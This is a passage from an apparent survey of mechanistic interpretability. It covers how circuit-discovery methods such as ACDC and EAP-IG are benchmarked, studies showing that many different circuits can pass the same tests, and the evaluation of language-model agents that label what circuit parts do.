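Earlier sections compared ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning partly by how many edges or nodes each method shared with a circuit found by hand. This comparison is quick and can show when a method misses a well-established head.

Matching a human-made circuit is a weak test of correctness. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the IOI answer key, with its 1,041 edges, probably contains unnecessary edges and lacks some important ones, and the people who made it had also reported gaps. The docstring key is worse. The full model's logit difference on that task averages 0.48, but the key's 37 edges give −1.6, so the human-made circuit usually scores a wrong answer above the correct one. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges did much better, at 0.58.

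A circuit can also score well on faithfulness without containing any of the heads in the human-made circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 highest-ranked parts from each with 15 heads of the human-made circuit. EAP-IG recovered nine of the heads. CD-T recovered none, because 12 of its 15 parts were MLP layers, but its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLP layers, so a comparison with the human-made circuit can't show whether CD-T was right to include them. Hsu and colleagues had found that CD-T recovered those heads very well, so differences in the software or the ranking may also partly explain why it recovered none here.

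The most basic limitation is that analysts can check a circuit against a known answer only for behaviours that people have already explained, not for new ones.

### Networks with known circuits

Another way to know the correct circuit in advance is to build the network around it. Tracr does this, but its networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition. A method could do well on them because of these peculiarities.

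Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks with known circuits. The collection has 86 transformers. One performs a simplified version of IOI, and the others run small programs like those used with Tracr. The training works as follows:

1. Assign each node of the chosen circuit to an attention head or MLP layer in a new transformer.
2. Run the circuit and the transformer on one input, but give a node, and the part assigned to it, the values they take on a second input. Train the transformer to produce the same output as the circuit.
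3. Make the same kind of replacement in parts that have no role in the circuit, and penalise any change in the output.
4. Train the transformer on the task itself, without replacements.

The team added the third step. Without it, a transformer can pass the second step while its unassigned parts still influence the answer. The team trained its 16 main models until they passed both kinds of replacement test on every validation example. Unassigned parts can still add a constant to the output, and the training constrains the models only on inputs that belong to the task.

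On these 16 models, ACDC clearly outperformed the version of subnetwork probing that selects nodes. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. To check whether their networks were realistic, Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts that ACDC rejected and measured the loss of accuracy. In 11 tasks, their networks responded more like ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's did. But the ordinary networks were trained on the same small tasks, so the check doesn't show that the team's networks resemble a language model.

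Known circuits can also serve as training data for a search method. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which learns from data arranged as nodes and edges, on 25 cases with known circuits. On 16 unseen cases, its median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. When the team stopped the network from passing information between related edges, the median was still 0.926, so most of the performance came from the properties of individual edges. The team also tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their quality check. They limit their conclusions to networks of this kind, and know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real language models.

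### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests search methods on a model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit and on four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark specifies the corrupted prompts, and a private test set for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

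Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the full model. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that has a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are areas:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, where higher is better
- CMD (circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, where 0 is best

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model. An invented example with only four sizes shows how they can favour different methods:

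| | 0% of edges | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.045 | 0.145 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Method A scores better on the circuit performance ratio (CPR) because its circuit outperforms the full model, while method B scores better on the circuit-model distance (CMD). CMD is more relevant for explaining how a model works.

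The next table shows some of the results. The first column of numbers is the area under the ROC curve on the model with the known circuit, where higher is better. The others are CMD, where lower is better.

| Method | Known IOI circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Harder ARC questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
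| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Plain EAP, a slower variant of EAP-IG and the learned mask were also competitive. Methods that scored whole nodes did badly because including a node also includes all of its outgoing edges.

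A method's results on the known circuit did not reliably predict its results elsewhere. Exact patching had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. EAP with average values beat EAP with corrupted values on the known circuit, but its CMD on GPT-2 small was almost ten times as high. The different measures may explain some of this, and the benchmark has only one model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that exact patching did worse because they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of cutting one edge doesn't always predict the effect of cutting many.

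CMD also gives little weight to circuits small enough for people to study. The human-made IOI circuit has about 3% of the edges, but sizes up to 5% make up only a twentieth of the range. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour at 2% of the edges and matched it perfectly at 5% and above would still have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the leading results for GPT-2 small.

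*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection. If a method correctly gives a high rank to parts that work against the right answer, it will include them early, which makes its smaller circuits less faithful and so raises its CMD.

### Later results on the benchmark

A 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these results. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on the private test data.

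One team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it used them to select edges. Because an edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others, the team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts (bootstrapping) and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, it replaced the usual edge-by-edge selection with integer programming, which treats each edge as a yes-or-no choice and searches for the best combination.

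This approach had a very low CMD on IOI, between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four language models. For Llama on the questions about colours, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

Another team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning, which it had initialised with EAP-IG's scores. This combination had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' faithfulness, averaged over all sizes, was 243%, so they are poor descriptions of the model.

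Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the score. Many entries covered only some of the models and tasks, and the comparison didn't measure running time.

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported results for RelP, the gradient method they had used to find circuits of neurons. On Llama-3.1, RelP had a lower CMD than every method in the original benchmark on three tasks, and the second-lowest CMD on the other two.

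### A working checklist

CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, combines six checks in one evaluation of a circuit:

| Check | What to calculate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness with corrupted values outside the circuit | A score far from 1 in either direction |
| Ablation | Faithfulness with zeros or averages outside the circuit | A negative score, or one far below the patching score |
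| Stability | Overlap between circuits from different samples of prompts, and the correlation between their rankings | Low overlap |
| Robustness | Patching score on altered prompts, divided by the original score | A large change after a mere paraphrase |
| Baselines | Score compared with random circuits, and with the parts that have the largest weights, at the same size | Little or no improvement |
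| Generalisation | Faithfulness on a related task, divided by faithfulness on the original one | A value near 0 |

The overlap used to measure stability is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of 100 parts that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. To compare a circuit with the random baselines, the library reports how many standard deviations its score is from their average. If the circuit scores 2.7 and the random circuits average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the circuit is 4.6 standard deviations above the average.

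No single measure is enough. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP and EAP-GP both had a patching score of 1.00, but their ablation scores were 0.88 and 0.22. In Gemma-2 2B, an analyst who looked only at patching and stability would have accepted EAP-IG's circuit, which had a perfect patching score and a stability of 0.81. But its ablation score was 0.24, and it did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit.

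The six checks don't include tests for completeness or minimality, or the search of a reset network, so the analyst has to run those separately. Even if a circuit passes everything, other circuits may pass too.

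## Testing whether a second analyst would find the same circuit

Two careful analysts can study the same behaviour in the same model and report different mechanisms if more than one circuit passes the tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. Several studies since 2025 suggest that circuits are often not identifiable under current tests. Researchers disagree about whether the competing circuits describe different computations or the same computation with different edges.

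### The smallest example

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the problem in a network with two internal nodes, A and B. The input *X* is 0 or 1, and each node copies it. The output is A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals *X*.

Suppose the analyst ablates a node by setting it to 0. With B ablated, the output equals A, which equals *X*, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. B alone and the pair are also perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only circuit that shows both routes, and still leaves A and B tied. No other general rule can separate them, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

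Testing interventions on single nodes settles the question. A circuit should predict what the full network does when the analyst forces one of its nodes to a chosen value:

| Test | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| *X* = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

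Only the circuit with both nodes gets every row right. The smaller circuits would also fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the model.

Adding a test either reduces the number of circuits that match the model perfectly or leaves it unchanged. In this example, though, the analyst already knew which interventions would separate the candidates. In a language model, a redundant route may be active only on some prompts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem.

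### Plausible findings in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many methods in the field return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

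Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For probes trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Much of the information the probes use is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

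The same comparison works for circuits. The analyst runs the whole search on *B* randomised networks and counts how many of them, *m*, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

(*m* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks produces a match, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, it is 3/21, or 0.14. Conmy and colleagues used "reset" networks as an early control of this kind.

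This test rules out spurious mechanisms, but it doesn't help an analyst choose when a network has several real ones. The OR network could outperform all its randomised copies and still have three faithful circuits. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because all three circuits give the correct output for every possible input.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's output perfectly when the rest of the network was removed.

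They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total. These readings can describe quite different procedures. For example, a network could compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. They copied neuron values from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Interventions like these settled the OR example, but here both of the algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a combined 159 different assignments to neurons. There are many more ways to pass with XOR because the analyst also chooses the algorithm and the neurons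 that represent each step. In the OR example, the meaning of each node was fixed, and the analyst chose only which nodes to include.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. This is mildly encouraging for language models, because they have to do many tasks with the same parts.

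Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. They accept that several explanations may be fine if each one predicts or controls the model well enough for its purpose. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on new ones, which matters to anyone using a circuit to predict a model's behavior. The networks they tested were tiny, and the circuits only had to pass an accuracy test. A completeness test might have eliminated many of them.

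### Analysing IOI in 15,840 ways

In August 2026, Mahale measured how much the choice of settings matters in a language model. He had published his analysis plan and pass marks before the main run. The study applied gradient-based search methods related to EAP to IOI in GPT-2 small, and varied seven choices:

- the search objective (seven options)
- the replacement method for removed edges (seven)
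- the corrupted prompts (four, for the five replacement methods that use them)
- the evaluation metric (four)
- the threshold for circuit size (three)
- the prompt variant (two)
- the sample of prompts (five)

Every option came from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 18,480 analyses, but every analysis that used one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 produced none.

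A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard claim about where in the model the behaviour mainly sits (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated how often two analyses gave different claims. If *N* analyses produce claims and *n* of them make a particular claim, the share of pairs that disagree is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

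with the sum running over the different claims. For example, suppose that five analyses point to early layers, four to late layers and one to middle layers. Then *F* = 1 − (20 + 12 + 0)/90, or 64%.

In the real study, *F* was 73.2%. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their distinct edges.

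Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contained every edge of a 10-edge circuit, their overlap would be only 0.1%. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, so they must account for most of the 3,107 cases of "early and distributed". The conflict between early and late layers therefore arises partly because some circuits include a large share of the model and others very little of it.

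Mahale tested for this by comparing only circuits of the same size and leaving size out of the claim. He also compared the results with random circuits of matching sizes:

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% | – |
| Same replacement method | 70.1% | – |
| Same search objective | 70.2% | – |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% | – |
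| Same circuit size, claim about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the disagreement to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. That average includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed with others of their size. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 edges, the share of same-size pairs that disagreed ranged from 34% to 58%, so the circuits small enough for a person to study were less consistent than the average suggests.

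The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Over all analyses, random circuits agreed with each other more often than the real ones did. But when only circuits of the same size are compared, the real ones agreed more often up to 200 edges, so the searches do find something about the model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often, because at that size they touch nearly every part of the model and almost always lead to the same claim.

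The choice of metric also affected which analyses passed the threshold. Almost all passed with comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but only 22% passed with sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do by itself. As a result, just over half of the 7,561 circuits came from analyses that used comprehensiveness.

### Circuits as evidence under the EU AI Act

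Mahale designed the claims to match the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. A provider might offer a circuit as part of this evidence. Mahale argues that the circuit would be weak evidence if a second analyst using the same tool on the same system would have filed a conflicting account.

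Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all and calculates the share that support the most common claim. That share should be at least 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on how strict the regulator is. The IOI claim reached 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, reached only 72.9%. The rule is not part of the Act. It measures agreement, so a claim could pass even if every method shared the same bias.

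The study covers one model and one task, and its circuits all came from related search methods. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when he published. The results show that settings can reverse the conclusion in a well-studied case, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, draws a different conclusion from differences between circuits. In its copying task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should predict the target. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the model's training data. They produced 75 circuits by running ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of prompts for each of four frequency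 bands and a mixed control.

The circuits differed even within a band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet a circuit from one sample worked almost exactly as well on the other samples.

The researchers tested whether edges found in only one band did something specific to that band by adding them to the edges common to all conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges for the same mechanism.

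A control showed that these tests can detect a real difference. The team trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with common words had 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. They also merged token positions, so an edge found at one position stays active at all of them, which could make circuits transfer more easily.

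### How the two studies measured function

| | Different settings | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, IOI | Five Pythia models, copying |
| What changed | Objective, replacement method, metric and other settings | How common the words were, and the sample |
| Search | EAP and related methods | ACDC, with a check using EAP-IG |
| Edge overlap | Median 4% | Averages from 37% to 79% |
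| Main test of function | Whether circuits get the same prompts right | Whether circuits and edges work on each other's prompts |

The studies seem to conflict most on whether different circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale found that two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement of 78% to 93% in its four larger models. But two circuits that are usually right will usually agree, whatever their mechanisms. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

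κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 82% gives κ = 0.

Mahale's average κ was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right. He takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable. But his smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, which is close to the rate expected from guessing between two names. Two circuits that barely do the task will have unrelated errors, which reveal little about how a working circuit does it. An analyst who also checked accuracy would probably have rejected these small circuits.

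The agreement in the Pythia models is no better evidence of a shared mechanism. On average, their circuits were right on 88% to 96% of prompts, depending on the model. Two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, which is nearly the same as the reported range.

The transfer results are more informative because they show that edges found in one condition also contribute to the model's output in another. The Pythia study also copied the full model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into a second prompt, whose words came from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. Copying worked best in later layers, so the result suggests that the model represents its answer in the same form across bands, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

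Both studies could be right about what they tested. Changing the prompts may lead ACDC to different versions of the same mechanism, while changing the metric or size threshold may lead an analyst to a different part of the model. Applying the transfer tests to Mahale's circuits would show whether the circuits that do the task share a working core, but nobody has done this yet.

### How many IOI circuits GPT-2 small contains

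Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits with only 96 edges in common. They also ran the mask search 20 times from different random starting points, without penalising overlap. The resulting circuits averaged 987 edges and almost always gave the right name, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

The objective strongly affected stability. When Edge Pruning only had to favour the right answer, its two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When it had to match the model's full distribution over next words, as measured by KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 34%. ACDC, which also uses KL divergence, was fairly stable too. Across runs that shuffled the order of testing the heads in each layer, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 were in every circuit. A strict objective therefore rules out some alternative circuits, but not all.

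The team's three-edge circuit shows how a lenient objective can mislead. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. With everything else set to zero, it picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Wang and colleagues had identified 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logit of the names it attends to. The circuit cuts off the head's query and key inputs, so the head probably attends to every position about equally. It would then lower the logit of "Mary", which occurs twice, more than that of "John", which occurs once, and this would be enough for the circuit to choose "John".

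Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why several faithful circuits can exist:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Two different sets of edges can then have the same total effect. If four edges add 2.0, 1.5, 2.2 and 1.3 to the logit difference, the first two total 3.5 and so do the last two.
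3. The totals don't have to match exactly. If the right answer leads every other token by 3.5, a circuit that changes each logit by less than 1.75 will still give that answer.

The theorem assumes that two sets of edges with matching effects and little overlap exist, so it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small contains them. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the size of the model, so some should have nearly the same total effects, but the count doesn't guarantee this. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows 2^156 circuits. If each of 200 prompts had only two distinguishable outcomes, there would be 2^200 possible combinations of outcomes, so every circuit could give a different one. The proof also ignores normalisation and treats the effects as linear, although removing most of a model is a large change. The circuits that the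 team found are stronger evidence than the theorem.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits within small groups of neurons. He asked models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

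| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Of these, questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each did the same | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the answer. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

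Two separate subsets that each change the answer may not be two separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' combined effect is roughly the sum of their individual effects. Suppose that six neurons each reduce the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three will change the answer, so the six contain two separate subsets that work. If the lead is 4.5, it takes five neurons, and any two sets of five must overlap. Whether a group looks unique can therefore depend on the model's confidence. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

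Another of his experiments shows why random neurons are not a sufficient control. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. These values were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular city.

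### What to vary and report

A small set of repeated searches can show whether a conclusion depends on one analyst's choices. Combining two replacement methods, two metrics and three samples of prompts gives 12 searches. Seth and colleagues reported that EAP-IG took 87 seconds on IOI in GPT-2 small, so 12 searches at that speed would take about 17 minutes. Repeating ACDC takes much more computation. The 75 circuits in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours.

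1. Write down the claim, the settings to try and the standard for agreement before running the searches. If the claim is that certain heads carry out a step, agreement about layers is not enough.
2. Vary the metric, replacement values, search objective and size threshold as well as the prompts. For ACDC, also shuffle the order of the heads within each layer.
3. Check that each circuit does the task, then compare circuits of the same size. Two random circuits with *k* edges each, from a graph with *E* edges, have an expected overlap of about *k* / (2*E* − *k*). For 200 edges in GPT-2 small, this is 0.3%.
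4. Test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others, and under their replacement values. Report accuracy and κ alongside the percentage of prompts on which the circuits agree.
5. Count how often each edge appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches and keeping the edges found in most of them. Test the resulting circuit again, because edges from different circuits may not work together.
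6. For a group of neurons, report the smallest subsets that produce the effect and the right answer's original lead. Include a control that uses values from similar prompts.
7. Report every circuit that passed, the share of searches that support the main claim, and how many searches returned no circuit under each setting.

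## Using language models to explain what the parts of a circuit do

A circuit that passes every test is still only a list of parts and connections. It may include head 9.9 without showing that this head copies names. Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of the IOI heads by studying attention patterns and altering prompts. Conmy and colleagues later automated the search for circuits but left the work of explaining the parts to people. Language models can now do much of that work cheaply, but the results are hard to score because a label can do well on common tests even if it is incomplete, guessed or remembered from a published paper.

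### Labelling a part from the text that activates it

The standard method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the procedure:

1. Find five text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts and the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description.
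3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new text, and ask it to predict the activation on each token from 0 to 10.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to words for relatives. From this description, it predicts activations of 0, 10, 0 and 0 for the words in "My aunt met John", while the real ones are 0, 8, 0 and 4. The description's score is the correlation between the two, which is 0.87 even though the description misses the response to "John". Even by this forgiving measure, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the model being explained had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

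In detection, a test that takes less compute, a judge model uses the description to predict only whether a passage will activate the part. Detection works poorly when the inactive passages are chosen at random. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the judge will still make few mistakes because few random passages contain "stop". The research group EleutherAI therefore takes its inactive passages from text that activates similar features.

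These tests also cover only what activates a part, but a circuit depends on what the part does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer John. The automatic description of the neuron's activations doesn't mention the name. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* found the same fault in 7 of 50 agent-written descriptions. Another 7 didn't cover enough of the text that activates the feature.

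Several systems now test and revise their first description. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports higher correlations than one-pass labelling in three models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the description after each round. One feature's first label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label added that the feature responds to informal French.

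A revised description came first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to four revisions competed against one original. With four revisions, one of them would come first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, went further in March and had an agent explain whole circuits. An interpretability agent is a language model that designs and runs experiments on another model and reports what its parts do. Theirs was based on Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers supplied the list of parts and 20 prompts, and the agent studied one part at a time with these tools:

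- activation patching
- the logit lens, which converts a part's output directly into scores for the next token, skipping all later layers
- the attention pattern of any head
- a list of the tokens in a prompt and their positions

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. For head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, it tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head "identifies and promotes human names as recipients". After the agent had described every part, Claude grouped the parts with similar descriptions.

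The team compared the results with six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Pythia-160M, year comparison, acronyms, object colours, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5, acting as judge, read each description and chose the published role that best matched it. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per analysis of a part.

For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of tool results, without being able to run more experiments. The two approaches did about equally well. Their descriptions often matched the published roles, but not consistently.

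The judge's task was easy in some cases. For example, the year-comparison circuit has only two published roles, one for its attention heads and one for its MLP layers, so a description that revealed only the type of part would be enough for a perfect score.

### Why agreement with published roles can mislead

The published roles are sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, where it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the head's behaviour on IOI prompts better than on ordinary text, but an agent that questioned it would lose marks.

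The published description of the box-tracking circuit puts 40 heads in one group that attends to the right object and copies it. But in a check on 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 gave the right object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time.

A correct answer may also come from memory. When the team asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it named most of the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect descriptions, so nothing in the agent's output revealed that it already knew the published answer.

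Guessing is harder to rule out. Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit but still proposed a plausible mechanism, in which the model links each object to its box, stores the link, finds the box in question and retrieves the object. This was broadly consistent with the published account, but most of it follows from the task itself, so the match shows little about whether Claude learned anything from the model's internals.

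To find out how much Claude relied on evidence, the team mixed the tool results with shuffled versions of themselves:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Accuracy on IOI barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell sharply above that. The fall shows that Claude was not simply reciting the roles from memory. Up to 0.7, Claude could have been relying on memory or still detecting the attention patterns despite the noise. For example, if a head gives "John" 0.8 of its attention on every prompt, then at α = 0.6 "John" keeps at least 0.32 and a random token gains 0.48. If the random token changes from prompt to prompt, the preference for the right name is still visible across prompts.

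Newer models will have read more papers about circuits, so recall is likely to become a bigger problem for this kind of test.

### Swapping heads that are said to do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swapped the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, separately from the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

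½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after each swap.

The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. If *a* is a head's average distance from its own group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.25, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group. These are the averages:

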